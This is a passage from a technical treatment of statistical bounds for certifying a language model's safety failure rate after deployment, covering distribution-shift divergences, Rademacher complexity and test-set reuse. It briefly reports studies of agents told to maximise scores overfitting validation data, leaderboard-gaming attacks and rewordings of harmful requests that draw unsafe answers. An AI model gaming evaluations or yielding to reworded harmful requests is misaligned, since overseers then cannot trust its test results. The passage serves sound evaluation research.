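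At α = 2 this bound is worse than the chi-squared bound, even though both use the same information. The Rényi proof doesn't subtract ε in the first step, so its bound does not reduce to ε when the distributions match. It would instead give √0.00235, or 4.8%. Mansour and colleagues describe their bound as almost tight because some deployment comes within a factor of [1 − d_α^(−(α−1))]^(1/α) of it. This factor is near 1 for large shifts, but it is 0.42 for the example release at α = 2.

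### Why some bounds shrink with the failure rate

The table shows each bound for the shift in the example release, at different test failure rates. It leaves out sampling error.

| Measure of the shift | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.01% | ε = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, 0.10 | 11% | 10.1% | 10.01% | 10.001% |
| Hellinger, 0.125 | 7.5% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Rényi with α = 2, 1.22 | 11% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 0.35% |
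| Chi-squared, 0.217 | 5.6% | 1.6% | 0.48% | 0.15% |
| Rényi with α = 10, 2.43 | 3.5% | 0.44% | 0.056% | 0.007% |
| Largest density ratio, 3 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.003% |

The bounds in the first two rows contain a term that doesn't depend on ε, so they improve little for a safer model. In the other rows every term contains ε, so the bounds fall towards zero as ε does, though at different rates. When the failure rate drops by a factor of 100, the bound from the density-ratio cap also drops by a factor of 100, but the chi-squared bound drops by a factor of only a little more than 10, because it depends on the square root of ε.

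The square root makes a strict target harder to meet. The chi-squared bound can certify a deployment failure rate of at most 0.5% only if the model fails on no more than about one test prompt in 9,000. With the density-ratio cap, one in 600 is enough. For the example release, the certified limits on the deployment failure rate are 5.3% by Hellinger distance, 2.8% by chi-squared and 0.90% by the density ratio, using the 95% upper limit of 0.30% on the test failure rate instead of the measured 0.235%.

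Ratio bounds also stay tighter over long conversations. If each user message is at most 1.02 times as likely in deployment as in the test, whatever came before it, then a fifty-turn conversation is at most 1.02^50 ≈ 2.7 times as likely. A failure rate of 1% in testing could then rise to at most 2.7%, whereas the additive bound with δ = 0.02 per turn allowed about 65%. But the ratio condition is much stricter, because it rules out any kind of message that the test never contained.

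A limit on the ratio also helps forecast the worst single response. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, study forecasts of the highest risk score in deployment, where the score measures how close a prompt brings the model to failure. If high scores are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the test, the score that one deployment prompt in n exceeds is no higher than the score that one test prompt in ρn exceeds. If ρ is 3, an evaluator forecasting the worst of ten million deployment prompts should therefore extrapolate the test results to thirty million. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the forecast is still not a guaranteed upper limit, because the extrapolation can be wrong.

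### Prompts that never occur in the test

Suppose that 0.1% of deployment prompts are of a kind that never occurs in the test, and that the other shares shrink in proportion. Total variation rises only from 0.10 to 0.101. But the largest density ratio, the χ² divergence and the Rényi divergences all become infinite, so their bounds no longer limit the failure rate. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) defines the χ² divergence only when every event with probability zero under Q (here, the test) also has probability zero under P (here, deployment), which excludes this case.

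A very small Q(x) has nearly the same effect. When the unusual encoding from the opening section grew from one prompt in 100,000 to 5% of traffic, χ² was about 250. For the model that fails on every such prompt, the chi-squared bound gives 5.0%, which is exactly right, so the large bound reflects a real danger.

The remedy is to allow a multiplier and a small remainder together. For any number γ of at least 1, define

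E_γ = the largest value of P(A) − γ × Q(A) over all sets A.

This is the hockey-stick divergence. At γ = 1 it equals the total variation distance, and *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Hockey-stick Divergence* (2026) notes that it is never larger than that for higher γ. *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) derives the maximum from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. It follows directly from the definition that

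R(P) ≤ γε + E_γ,

and *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) proves an equivalent statement in terms of density ratios: apart from a remainder of E_γ, no event is more than γ times as likely under P as under Q.

In the original example, E_γ falls from 0.10 at γ = 1 to 0.05 at γ = 2 and 0 at γ = 3. The lowest limit comes from γ = 3 for failure rates below 5% and from γ = 1 for rates between 5% and 40%. Choosing the best γ for each ε gives the exact worst case. With the unseen 0.1% included, E_3 is 0.001, so the limit is 3 × 0.235% + 0.1% = 0.805%. The unseen prompts raise the limit only in proportion to their number, and the multiplier still limits failures on the remaining prompts.

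Privacy researchers already use this inequality. An algorithm satisfies differential privacy if changing one person's record can at most multiply the probability of any output by a fixed factor and add a small constant. Dong and colleagues show that the full curve is equivalent to an infinite collection of these pairs of factor and constant. They prefer the curve because a single pair loses information when an analyst combines several steps.

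Like δ, E_γ is a maximum over all sets of prompts, so in practice a company can put an upper limit on it only by knowing how the prompt distributions are constructed, for example from fixed populations in known shares.

### Wasserstein distance and similar prompts

Unlike the measures so far, the Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability has to move on average, so a small change of wording in every prompt hardly affects it. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prefer it because it is still meaningful when the two distributions have no inputs in common.

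To turn this distance into a bound, a company has to assume that the model's failure probability varies smoothly. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of h, the most that the failure probability can change per unit of distance between prompts. If the Wasserstein distance is W, then

R(P) ≤ R(Q) + L × W.

The proof pairs test prompts with deployment prompts so that the average distance within a pair is W. Within each pair, the failure probabilities differ by at most L times the distance, and averaging over the pairs gives the bound. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions: a valid upper limit on W, a known limit on L, and no change in the correct outcome for a given input. For large neural networks, the condition on L is the hardest to meet. Weber and colleagues cite a proof that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for networks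 built from simple components, so no efficient method is known for all cases.

For rare failures, a company can tell that the bound is too loose without computing L exactly. Suppose the embeddings have length one, so no two prompts are more than 2 apart, and W is 0.014, about the size that Kaur measured between benchmarks and chat logs using a related distance. To guarantee that the example release's failure rate stays below 0.5%, the bound must allow a rise of no more than 0.265 percentage points, so L must be at most 0.19. But any model that always fails on one prompt and never fails on another has an L of at least 0.5, so the bound allows a rise of at least 0.7 points.

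Real models are much less smooth than that. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, an English-Chinese mixture, and an indirect question. They sent all five forms to five models at temperature 0. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe response in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form. Chance doesn't explain this, because when they sent the original form to two of the models five times, the safety verdict never changed.

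The average rates moved much less. Across the five models, the share of unsafe responses was between 8% and 13% for every form, and most of the statistically significant changes were improvements. A shift in wording unrelated to the model's weaknesses may therefore do little harm, even though individual outcomes flip. The risk is greater when a user tries several wordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe responses to 14.9% of the original requests, but 27.8% of the requests drew an unsafe response in at least one form. If users settled on whichever form worked, the failure rate would nearly double even though the requests meant the same thing.

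Zhou and colleagues didn't measure distances between embeddings, and a translation may lie far from its original. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, provide a closer test with about 10,000 harmless prompts. They kept a paraphrase only if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the original, which puts the two at most 0.89 apart. They describe models that answer one version of a request and refuse another. If a model always refuses one version and always answers another at that distance, L is at least 1.1. At a similarity of 0.95, L is at least 3.2. With W = 0.014, these two values of L would allow the refusal rate to rise by 1.6 or 4.4 points. Those limits could still be useful for over-refusal, which is common, but not for a failure that the company tolerates once in 200 prompts.

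Kumar and colleagues avoid the smoothness assumption by changing the system so that each input is randomly altered before it reaches the model. Two nearby inputs then produce largely overlapping sets of altered versions, so the average outcome varies smoothly even if the model's own responses change abruptly. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the accuracy changes by at most erf(W/(2√2 × σ)), where erf is the error function, about 1.13 times its input when the input is small. The method gave useful guarantees for images under changes of colour and brightness. If it could be applied to text embeddings, keeping the rise to 0.265 points at W = 0.014 would require noise with a σ of about 2.1 in every coordinate. That is more than the largest possible distance between two prompts, so the noise would erase the request.

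A small Wasserstein distance is also weak evidence about the most extreme failures. Schwarzer and Niekum construct a deployment distribution in which two prompts in a million are of a much riskier kind than any in the test. In one version, the Wasserstein distance between the test and deployment risk scores is below 0.00005, and so is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio. Yet one deployment prompt in a million reaches a risk score that only about one test prompt in 20 billion reaches.

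### Distances over a limited set of events

Total variation allows for a change in the probability of any set of prompts, but the bound depends only on the set of prompts the model fails. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) therefore consider only the sets that classifiers in some family H can pick out. Their distance d_H is twice the largest change in probability over those sets. It is never larger than twice the total variation distance, and unlike total variation, it can be estimated from samples of ungraded prompts.

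The estimate is accurate when the family is simple. Its VC dimension d is the largest number of points that its classifiers can divide into two groups in every possible way. With m prompts from each side and 95% confidence, the true d_H exceeds the measured one by at most

4 × √((d × ln(2m) + ln 40)/m).

For this distance, unlike for total variation, failing to find a difference is evidence of similarity, but the margin of error is wide. A linear classifier on embeddings of 999 numbers has a VC dimension of 1,000, and with a million prompts from each side, the margin on the gap (half of d_H) is 0.24. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 100 billion prompts from each side, or 28 years of the company's traffic at ten million a day. Real estimates are usually better than this worst-case formula implies, but a certificate for rare failures has to use a guaranteed margin.

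The family must also contain the right set. A new model's failures may depend on the wording, the language and the whole history of a conversation, and no one has reason to think that a linear classifier can pick them out. A family rich enough to contain them would have such a high VC dimension that the estimate would be useless. Ben-David and colleagues handle a similar mismatch with an extra term. In a safety evaluation, it works as follows. Let g be a classifier from the family that predicts from the prompt whether the model will fail, and let λ be its error rate in testing plus its error rate in deployment. Then

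R(P) ≤ R(Q) + ½ × d_H + λ.

The proof replaces the model's failures with g's predictions under P, moves from P to Q, and then replaces the predictions with the failures under Q. Each replacement adds one of the two error rates to the bound, and the move adds half of d_H.

λ is misleading for rare failures. A classifier that always predicts "safe" is wrong only when the model fails, so its λ is R(Q) + R(P). That is only 0.66% in the example release, but the company can't calculate it without knowing R(P), which the bound was supposed to limit. Any other g has the same problem, because its error rate in deployment depends on grades the company doesn't have. Gokavarapu and colleagues remark that such a term may be as hard to find as the solution to the original learning problem.

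*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extends the distance to other kinds of loss, such as a severity score. Its discrepancy distance is the most that the average disagreement between any two functions in the family changes from one distribution to the other. The paper also replaces λ with terms that involve the best function for each distribution, which can make the bound up to three times lower. In its most favourable case, the family has only one function h, and the bound on h's deployment loss is that same deployment loss plus the discrepancy. A safety evaluation of one finished model is this case, so the bound depends on the unknown deployment loss it is meant to limit. The theory is meant for a learner who must choose among many functions and wants to know how close the choice comes to the best one.

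### The impossibility results of 2010

It is natural to hope that a cleverer method could do without the extra term. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that for learning algorithms this hope is vain. They consider an algorithm that receives graded examples from one distribution and ungraded examples from another, and three assumptions that might help it:

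- the two distributions of inputs are similar
- some classifier in the family has a low error on both
- each input has the same correct answer in both, an assumption known as covariate shift.

If either of the first two assumptions is missing, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed with only the other two. Covariate shift, which many methods rely on, is therefore a weak assumption. The equivalent assumption in a safety evaluation is that the model responds to each prompt as it did in the test. Even a company that could prove this would still need to know something about how P and Q differ or where the model fails.

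Ben David and colleagues also examine reweighting, in which the learner gives each graded example more or less weight so that the sample resembles the new distribution. They construct pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, but reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other. This counts against reweighting individual prompts by an estimated density ratio when the company can't name the populations. It doesn't undermine the reweighted estimate of 0.425% for the example release, because that estimate assumes fixed populations, all of which the company tested.

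The theorems apply only when the algorithm sees no graded examples from the new distribution. A company that grades 600 random deployment prompts and finds no failures can certify, by the rule of three, a failure rate of at most 0.5% with 95% confidence, without measuring any distance. The model in the example, which fails on 0.425% of deployment prompts, would produce no failures in 600 prompts only 8% of the time, so to certify it the company would need a larger sample and a test that allows some failures. The company would also need deployment prompts before the release.

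## Rademacher complexity and when an evaluation needs it

The 95% limit of 0.30% on the example release's failure rate under Q is valid only if the company finished the model before running it on the 20,000 prompts. Companies often run many versions of a model on the same prompts and release one that did well, so that version's good score is partly luck. Rademacher complexity measures how much luck can improve the chosen version's score, given the set of versions it was chosen from. Bounds based on it cover every version in the set at once, so they stay valid whichever one the company picks.

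### Matching random signs

Suppose a company has a set F of candidates. They could be checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), system prompts for one model, or thresholds for a filter that blocks unsafe responses. For a candidate f, let f(x) be 1 if its response to prompt x is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Take n test prompts and toss a fair coin for each, so that every prompt gets a random sign σ of +1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity is

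Rad_S(F) = average over all sign patterns of [ max over f in F of (1/n) × Σ σ_i f(x_i) ].

The sum is large when a candidate's failures fall on the plus signs. Because the signs are random, a candidate can match them only by chance, and a large, varied set is more likely to contain one that does. The expected Rademacher complexity, Rad_n(F), is the average of Rad_S(F) over all samples of n prompts from Q.

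With three prompts and three candidates, the calculation fits in a small table. Candidate A never fails, B fails on prompt 1, and C fails on prompts 2 and 3.

| Signs | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| + + − | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| + − + | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| + − − | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| − + + | 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| − + − | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| − − + | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
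| − − − | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The last column averages 7/8, and dividing by the three prompts gives a complexity of 0.29. A single candidate has a complexity of 0, because its sums cancel out over the eight patterns. If the set had a candidate for each of the eight possible pass/fail combinations, then for every pattern some candidate would fail on exactly the prompts with plus signs, and the complexity would be 0.5, the maximum.

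The maximum complexity is 1 in the lecture slides *Rademacher Complexity*, which score each outcome as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, double the sum and take its absolute value, so even a single candidate can have a complexity above zero. As with total variation distance, a reader has to check which convention a published number uses before putting it into a bound.

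### The uniform bound

Let η be the accepted chance of error, 0.05 for 95% confidence. Abernethy (2015), in *Rademacher Complexity and Massart's Lemma*, proves that with probability at least 1 − η, every candidate in F satisfies

true failure rate ≤ measured failure rate + 2 × Rad_n(F) + √(ln(1/η)/(2n)).

The proof follows the worst surprise in the set, meaning the largest amount by which any candidate's true failure rate exceeds its measured one.

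1. Replacing one test prompt changes each measured rate by at most 1/n, so it changes the worst surprise by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality then implies that the worst surprise exceeds its own average by more than √(ln(1/η)/(2n)) with probability at most η.
2. To limit that average, imagine a second sample of n prompts from Q and replace each true failure rate with the rate on this second sample. The average of the maximum can only go up.
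3. Both samples come from Q, so swapping the first prompt of one with the first prompt of the other makes no difference on average, and the same goes for every other pair. Toss a coin to decide each swap. The coin tosses are the random signs.
4. Separate the two samples. Each contributes at most Rad_n(F), which is where the factor of two comes from.

Steps 2 to 4 are called symmetrisation. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) contains a computer-checked version of the swapping step.

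A company can compute the empirical complexity from the one sample it has, without averaging over all possible samples. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gives a bound that uses 2 × Rad_S(F), with a wider confidence term of 3 × √(ln(2/η)/(2n)). Bartlett and Mendelson show that a single draw of random signs usually gives a good estimate of the complexity. A computer can calculate this estimate almost instantly for a list of 200 candidates. For the set of all models that a company could train, the calculation is infeasible. It would also be pointless, because such a set could probably match almost any pattern of signs on 20,000 prompts, and with a complexity near 0.5 the bound would exceed 100%.

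### One finished model

When F contains one model, the complexity is zero and the bound reduces to Hoeffding's inequality, which adds 0.87 percentage points at 20,000 prompts. The limit for the example release is then 1.1%, while the exact binomial limit is 0.30%. Both limits are valid, but Hoeffding's is higher because it allows for the sampling error at a failure rate of 50%, where that error is greatest.

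A company that tests one finished model on fresh prompts does not need Rademacher complexity. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, urged researchers who report the accuracy of classifiers to switch to the binomial limit, which he called the "test set bound". If anyone used the results on those prompts to choose between versions of the model, the prompts are no longer fresh, and the ordinary binomial limit does not apply to the chosen version.

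### Why the winner's score is flattering

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) compares selection to picking an archer for a competition after each candidate has taken one trial shot. With enough poor archers in the trial, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck and get picked.

Suppose 200 candidates all have a true failure rate of 0.235%, and their results on the 20,000 prompts are independent. Each fails about 47 times on average, but half the time the best candidate fails 29 times or fewer. The ordinary 95% upper limit for 29 failures is 0.20%, which is below the true rate. In this set-up, the "95%" limit for the best candidate would be wrong almost every time. Real checkpoints share most of their weaknesses, so their results are correlated, and selecting the best one biases its measured failure rate less.

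The simplest correction is the union bound. The company divides its 5% chance of error equally among the 200 candidates and computes each limit with an error chance of 0.025%. The limit for 29 failures is then 0.26%, which is above the true rate.

### 200 candidates and 20,000 prompts

Now suppose the example release was one of 200 candidates, the company fixed the list before testing, and no candidate failed more than 47 times. The company releases a candidate with 47 failures because those with fewer refused too many harmless requests.

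Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, start from the usual textbook method, which combines the union bound with Hoeffding's inequality. For N candidates it adds √(ln(N/η)/(2n)) to the measured rate, or 1.4 percentage points here. (The two-sided version adds 1.5.)

The Rademacher bound needs a value for the complexity. For a finite set, Massart's lemma provides an upper limit. If there are N candidates and none fails on more than k of the n prompts, then

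Rad_S(F) ≤ √(2k × ln N)/n.

For a candidate with 47 failures, the sum has 47 random signs and is typically about √47, or 7, away from zero. Taking the largest of N such sums multiplies this typical distance by at most √(2 ln N), which is 3.3 for 200 candidates.

Someone who knows nothing about the failure rates has to set k = n. The complexity is then at most 0.023, and the bound adds 2 × 2.3 + 0.87 = 5.5 points. Scoring outcomes as ±½ instead of 1 and 0 halves the complexity term without changing the meaning. The bound still adds 3.2 points, more than twice what Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound adds.

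With k = 47, Massart's lemma gives a complexity of only 0.0011, so doubling it adds 0.22 points. Because this figure comes from the actual sample, the company has to use the wider confidence term, which adds another 2.9 points. The bound adds 3.1 points in total, nearly all of it from a term that does not depend on the candidates.

That term is so wide because McDiarmid's inequality, like Hoeffding's, ignores how rarely the candidates fail. In a test of 20,000 prompts, the number of failures has a standard deviation of 71 if the failure rate is 50%, but only about 7 if it is 0.235%. For rare failures, the bound therefore has to use the variance. Maurer and Pontil prove that with probability at least 1 − η, every candidate satisfies

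true rate ≤ measured rate + √(2V × ln(2N/η)/n) + 7 × ln(2N/η)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of that candidate's results, 0.0023 for 47 failures. The two extra terms are 0.15 and 0.10 points.

| Method | Added to the measured 0.235% | 95% limit under Q |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial, one model and no selection | 0.06 points | 0.30% |
| Exact binomial with union bound, 200 candidates | 0.14 points | 0.38% |
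| Maurer and Pontil's variance bound | 0.25 points | 0.49% |
| Hoeffding with union bound | 1.4 points | 1.7% |
| Rademacher, using the cap of 47 failures | 3.1 points | 3.3% |
| Rademacher, no cap on failures | 5.5 points | 5.7% |

The exact binomial limit is again the lowest for pass/fail grades. The variance bound is more useful for severity scores, which don't follow a binomial distribution. Choosing among 200 candidates raises the exact limit by only 0.08 points compared with testing a single model, because the limit grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

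### When the candidates can't be counted

The union bound needs a finite list, but a filter threshold can be any number. Suppose the model gives 47 unsafe responses before filtering, and the filter blocks every response with a risk score above the threshold. As the company raises the threshold, the unsafe responses get through one at a time, in order of risk score. The signed sum therefore moves like a random walk of 47 steps, whose highest point is about 5 on average. The complexity is 5/20,000 = 0.00025, less than a quarter of Massart's limit for 200 arbitrary candidates, even though there are infinitely many thresholds.

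Rademacher complexity is useful here because it depends on how differently the candidates behave, while the union bound depends only on how many there are. Seldin likewise notes that a set's "richness" matters more than its number of members. For infinite sets, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) replaces the logarithm of the candidate count in Massart's lemma with a measure of how many clearly different candidates the set contains.

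The basic bound would still add its 2.9-point confidence term. *Localized Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2002) derives bounds from local averages, which cover only part of the set, such as the candidates with low variance. These bounds suit rare failures when the set of candidates is infinite. A company can avoid the problem by writing down 200 thresholds before the test and using the exact binomial limit with the union bound.

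### Candidates designed after seeing the scores

Every bound so far requires the company to fix the set of candidates before the test. But developers usually look at the scores, change the model, and test it again on the same prompts. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) explains that the new model then depends on the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly. This happens even if the developers never see the prompts, because the scores carry information about them.

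In the worst case, scores are inflated much more than they are for a fixed list. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, cite the known result that, for yes-or-no prediction tasks, someone who has seen k scores on n items can build a classifier whose score is too high by an amount proportional to √(k/n). For 200 scores and 20,000 items, √(k/n) is 10 percentage points, while the corresponding quantity for a fixed list, √((ln k)/n), is 1.6 points.

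Allouah and Duchi carried out such an attack on four collections of language-model benchmarks. They created thousands of "routers" that each sent every prompt to one of two models at random, then used the leaderboard's feedback to combine the routers by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the 90th-percentile gap across trials between the reused and held-out scores, averaged over the four collections, was 4.1 points. When it showed results by task for every router that no earlier router had beaten on every task, the gap was 8.4 points. In 95% of those trials, the attacker came first on the reused test but not on the held-out one.

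Their theory explains why detailed feedback is worse. With a fixed number of criteria, the required test size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of that logarithm, the required test size grows with the square root of the number of submissions. A safety evaluation with separate scores for 16 policy areas gives developers many criteria to optimise.

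Ordinary development has done far less harm than an attack could. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude-based agents develop models for eight machine-learning tasks. They suggest that reusing a test set does little damage because a fresh agent can reproduce most successful strategies from a 32-token prompt, which is too short to carry much information about the test set. When they gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the score was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

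Automated development makes it easy to reuse a test set many times. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a language model propose changes to a classifier for 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round and the same test set throughout. Under some existing methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes did not improve the classifier on held-out data. Their method, which shows the proposer only which change was accepted, if any, produced no false acceptances. Its final classifiers were within 0.04 points of the best alternative.

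Such methods work because short feedback limits the number of possible histories. Suppose a company develops 200 candidates one after another, learns only whether each beats the best so far, and sees a new best at most seven times, counting the first candidate. About 80 billion histories are possible, and each determines which model the company ends up with. Dividing the 5% chance of error among these histories gives an exact limit of 0.57% for 47 failures, compared with 0.38% for a fixed list of 200. The increase is small because the limit depends mainly on the natural logarithm of the number of histories, which is only about 25.

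### Selection on safety benchmarks

In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured the effect of selection on the HELM Safety benchmark, using results from 44 models on 393 harmful requests. They compared the model with the least harm on the scored requests to the model a company would have chosen using other requests. When they split the requests at random, the first model looked better by 0.3 percentage points in pools of two models and by 3.0 points in the full pool of 44. Each split scored only about 80 requests, so the effect would be much smaller in a test of 20,000 prompts.

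When the scored requests came from categories absent from the other requests, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.3 points. In the full pool, the model chosen on the scored requests had a harm rate of zero, while the model chosen on other categories had a rate of 11.3%. Chance accounts for only part of that difference, because different models are safest in different categories. The study covers a choice among finished models, so it doesn't show whether developers have tuned their models to these benchmarks.

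### A held-out set

The simplest remedy is to divide the prompts before development starts. If the company uses 10,000 of its 20,000 prompts for all its choices and runs only the final model on the other 10,000, the ordinary binomial limit is valid however it made those choices. With 24 failures in 10,000, the limit is 0.34%, lower than the 0.38% for a fixed list of 200 candidates tested on all 20,000 prompts. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which presents a safety patch for fine-tuned models, also reserves about 40% of each benchmark's prompts for scoring. All variants of the same template should go on the same side of the split, because otherwise the held-out prompts are near copies of those used in development.

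A company that fails its held-out test will want to fix the model and try again. To allow for this, it can set a maximum number of attempts in advance and tell the developers only whether each attempt passed. If it stops at the first pass, the only possible history before each attempt is that all earlier attempts failed. Dividing the allowed chance of error by the maximum number of attempts is therefore enough, even though the developers redesign the model after each failure. With five attempts allowed, the limit for 24 failures rises from 0.34% to 0.38%.

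### Selection under the wrong mixture

All these bounds, including the one from a held-out set, limit only the difference between a sample and the distribution it came from. The certified 0.38% for the 200 candidates therefore needs a transfer bound before it can apply to deployment traffic. The additive bound raises it to 10.4% for the shift in the example release, and the density-ratio cap raises it to 1.1%.

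Selection can also favour the wrong model when the mixture changes. Suppose a second model fails 6 times on English chat, 3 times on developers' prompts, 30 times in low-resource languages and 5 times with people in distress. It has 44 failures and the example release has 47, so it would be selected on the evaluation mixture. If these rates are exact, its failure rate in deployment is 0.515%, compared with 0.425% for the example release.

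## Rademacher bounds when the data are a mixture

The company in the last example chose the model with 44 failures in the test, although the one with 47 would fail less often after release. It could have avoided the mistake by comparing the models under the deployment shares, or under every set of shares it thought possible. Uniform bounds extend to this kind of choice as long as the test includes prompts from every population.

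Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, proved such a bound for federated learning, in which many phones or other devices help to train one model without sharing their data. The devices that supply most of the data may not be the ones on which most people use the model. In their example, the data come mainly from expensive phones, where 70% of users are software engineers or other technical people. Most phones in use belong to a population in which only 5% are technical users.

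Suppose everyone in one population answers yes to a question, and half the people in another do. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both learns to predict yes with probability 3/4. Its log loss, a score that penalises confident wrong predictions, is 0.84 on the evenly split population, and more data in the same proportions would not lower it. A model that predicts yes with probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 on both populations, so its worst-case loss is lower. Mohri and colleagues therefore choose a set of possible mixtures and look for the model with the lowest worst-case loss over that set.

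### One bound for many possible shares

A share vector is a list of shares, one for each population, that add up to 1. Suppose the company has n_k test prompts from population k and n in total. For any share vector p, it can reweight a candidate's measured failure rates by the shares in p, just as it did for the deployment shares. With probability at least 1 − η, every candidate in F and every share vector p in the chosen set satisfy

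failure rate under p ≤ reweighted rate + 2 × Rad_p(F) + τ + √(skewness × ln(C/η)/(2n)).

C and τ appear because the chosen set usually contains infinitely many share vectors. The proof uses a finite list of C vectors instead, chosen so that every vector in the set differs from some vector on the list by at most τ in total across its shares. If the company cares about only one share vector, C is 1 and τ is 0.

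Rad_p(F) is the weighted Rademacher complexity, in which each prompt counts in proportion to its weight in the reweighted rate:

Rad_p(F) = average of [ max over f in F of Σ_k (p_k/n_k) × Σ_i σ_ki f(x_ki) ],

where x_ki is prompt i from population k and σ_ki is its random sign. The average runs over both the signs and the samples.

The skewness measures how unevenly the weights fall on the prompts. With q_k = n_k/n for the shares in the test, it is

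skewness = Σ p_k²/q_k = 1 + χ²,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two lists of shares. It enters the proof through McDiarmid's inequality, which needs to know how much any single prompt can change the result. In the example release, one prompt in a low-resource language can change the reweighted rate by 0.15/1,000, or 0.015 percentage points. One English chat prompt can change it by 0.50/12,000, or 0.004 points. McDiarmid's inequality adds up the squares of these amounts over all 20,000 prompts, and the total is the skewness divided by n.

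The published proof spells out the error from moving to the neighbouring vector in the finite list for the true failure rates, but not for the measured ones. Each move adds at most τ/2, so the single τ in the theorem covers both. Strictly, the complexity and the skewness should also be those of the neighbour. The bound still holds if a company uses the largest value of each over the set and the list.

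For the deployment shares in the example release,

skewness = 0.50²/0.60 + 0.25²/0.25 + 0.15²/0.05 + 0.10²/0.10 = 1.217.

The bound is therefore as wide as it would be with about 16,400 prompts (20,000/1.217) drawn directly from the deployment mixture. For one finished model, the Rademacher complexity is zero and the confidence term is 0.95 percentage points instead of 0.87. The upper bound on the deployment failure rate is 0.425% + 0.95%, or about 1.4%. The additive bound, with the same kind of confidence term, is 0.235% + 0.87% + 10%, or 11.1%.

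The additive bound allows ten points for the shift. The reweighted rate already includes the effect of the shift, as measured in the test, so the company only has to allow for a somewhat larger sampling error.

But the theorem requires test prompts from every population, and each population must send the same kinds of prompts after release as in testing. If some q_k is zero while p_k is not, the skewness is infinite. It is also large when a population's share grows from almost nothing. If the company separated Yoruba from Khmer speakers, as in the earlier example, and the Yoruba share went from 0.005 to 0.105, the skewness would be 3.0 and the 20,000 prompts would count as about 6,600. Mohri and colleagues point to a lower bound on the error that also contains the skewness, so some reduction of this kind is unavoidable.

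### What the skewness leaves out

The figure of 16,400 is too high for the example release. McDiarmid's inequality treats results as equally variable in every population, but they vary more in low-resource languages, where the model fails most often and the prompts have the most weight. The reweighted estimate has a standard error of 0.07 points, the same as a direct sample of about 8,500 deployment prompts would give. Uneven sampling has therefore reduced the test's effective sample size by more than half, compared with the reduction of less than a fifth implied by the skewness.

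The theorem's limit of 1.4% is still well above the 0.74% that the company got by computing an exact limit for each population and weighting the four limits by the deployment shares. Like Hoeffding's inequality, the theorem allows for as much sampling error as there would be with a model that fails half the time.

The four exact limits also stay valid whatever the shares turn out to be, because each one concerns a single population's failure rate, so the company needs no list of share vectors. Suppose the share of low-resource languages could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25, with any increase taken from English chat. To use the theorem, the company could list 100 share vectors along that range, with τ = 0.002. At the top of the range, the reweighted rate is 0.615%, the skewness is 1.87, and the theorem's limit is 2.7%. Weighting the four exact limits by the same shares gives about 1.0%.

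If the company knows nothing about the future shares, the set contains every possible share vector. The skewness is then largest for a deployment that consists entirely of the population with the fewest test prompts. In the example release, this skewness is 20. Dividing the 20,000 test prompts by 20 gives 1,000, the number of low-resource prompts in the test. The other 19,000 prompts provide no information about that deployment. The exact limit for this case is about 3.2%.

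Choosing among 200 candidates doesn't change the comparison much. The company can divide its 5% chance of error among 800 exact limits, one for each candidate in each of the four populations. For a candidate with the same failures as the example release, weighting its four limits by the deployment shares gives about 1.0%. The weighted Rademacher bound, using Massart's lemma and no cap on the number of failures, gives 6.5%.

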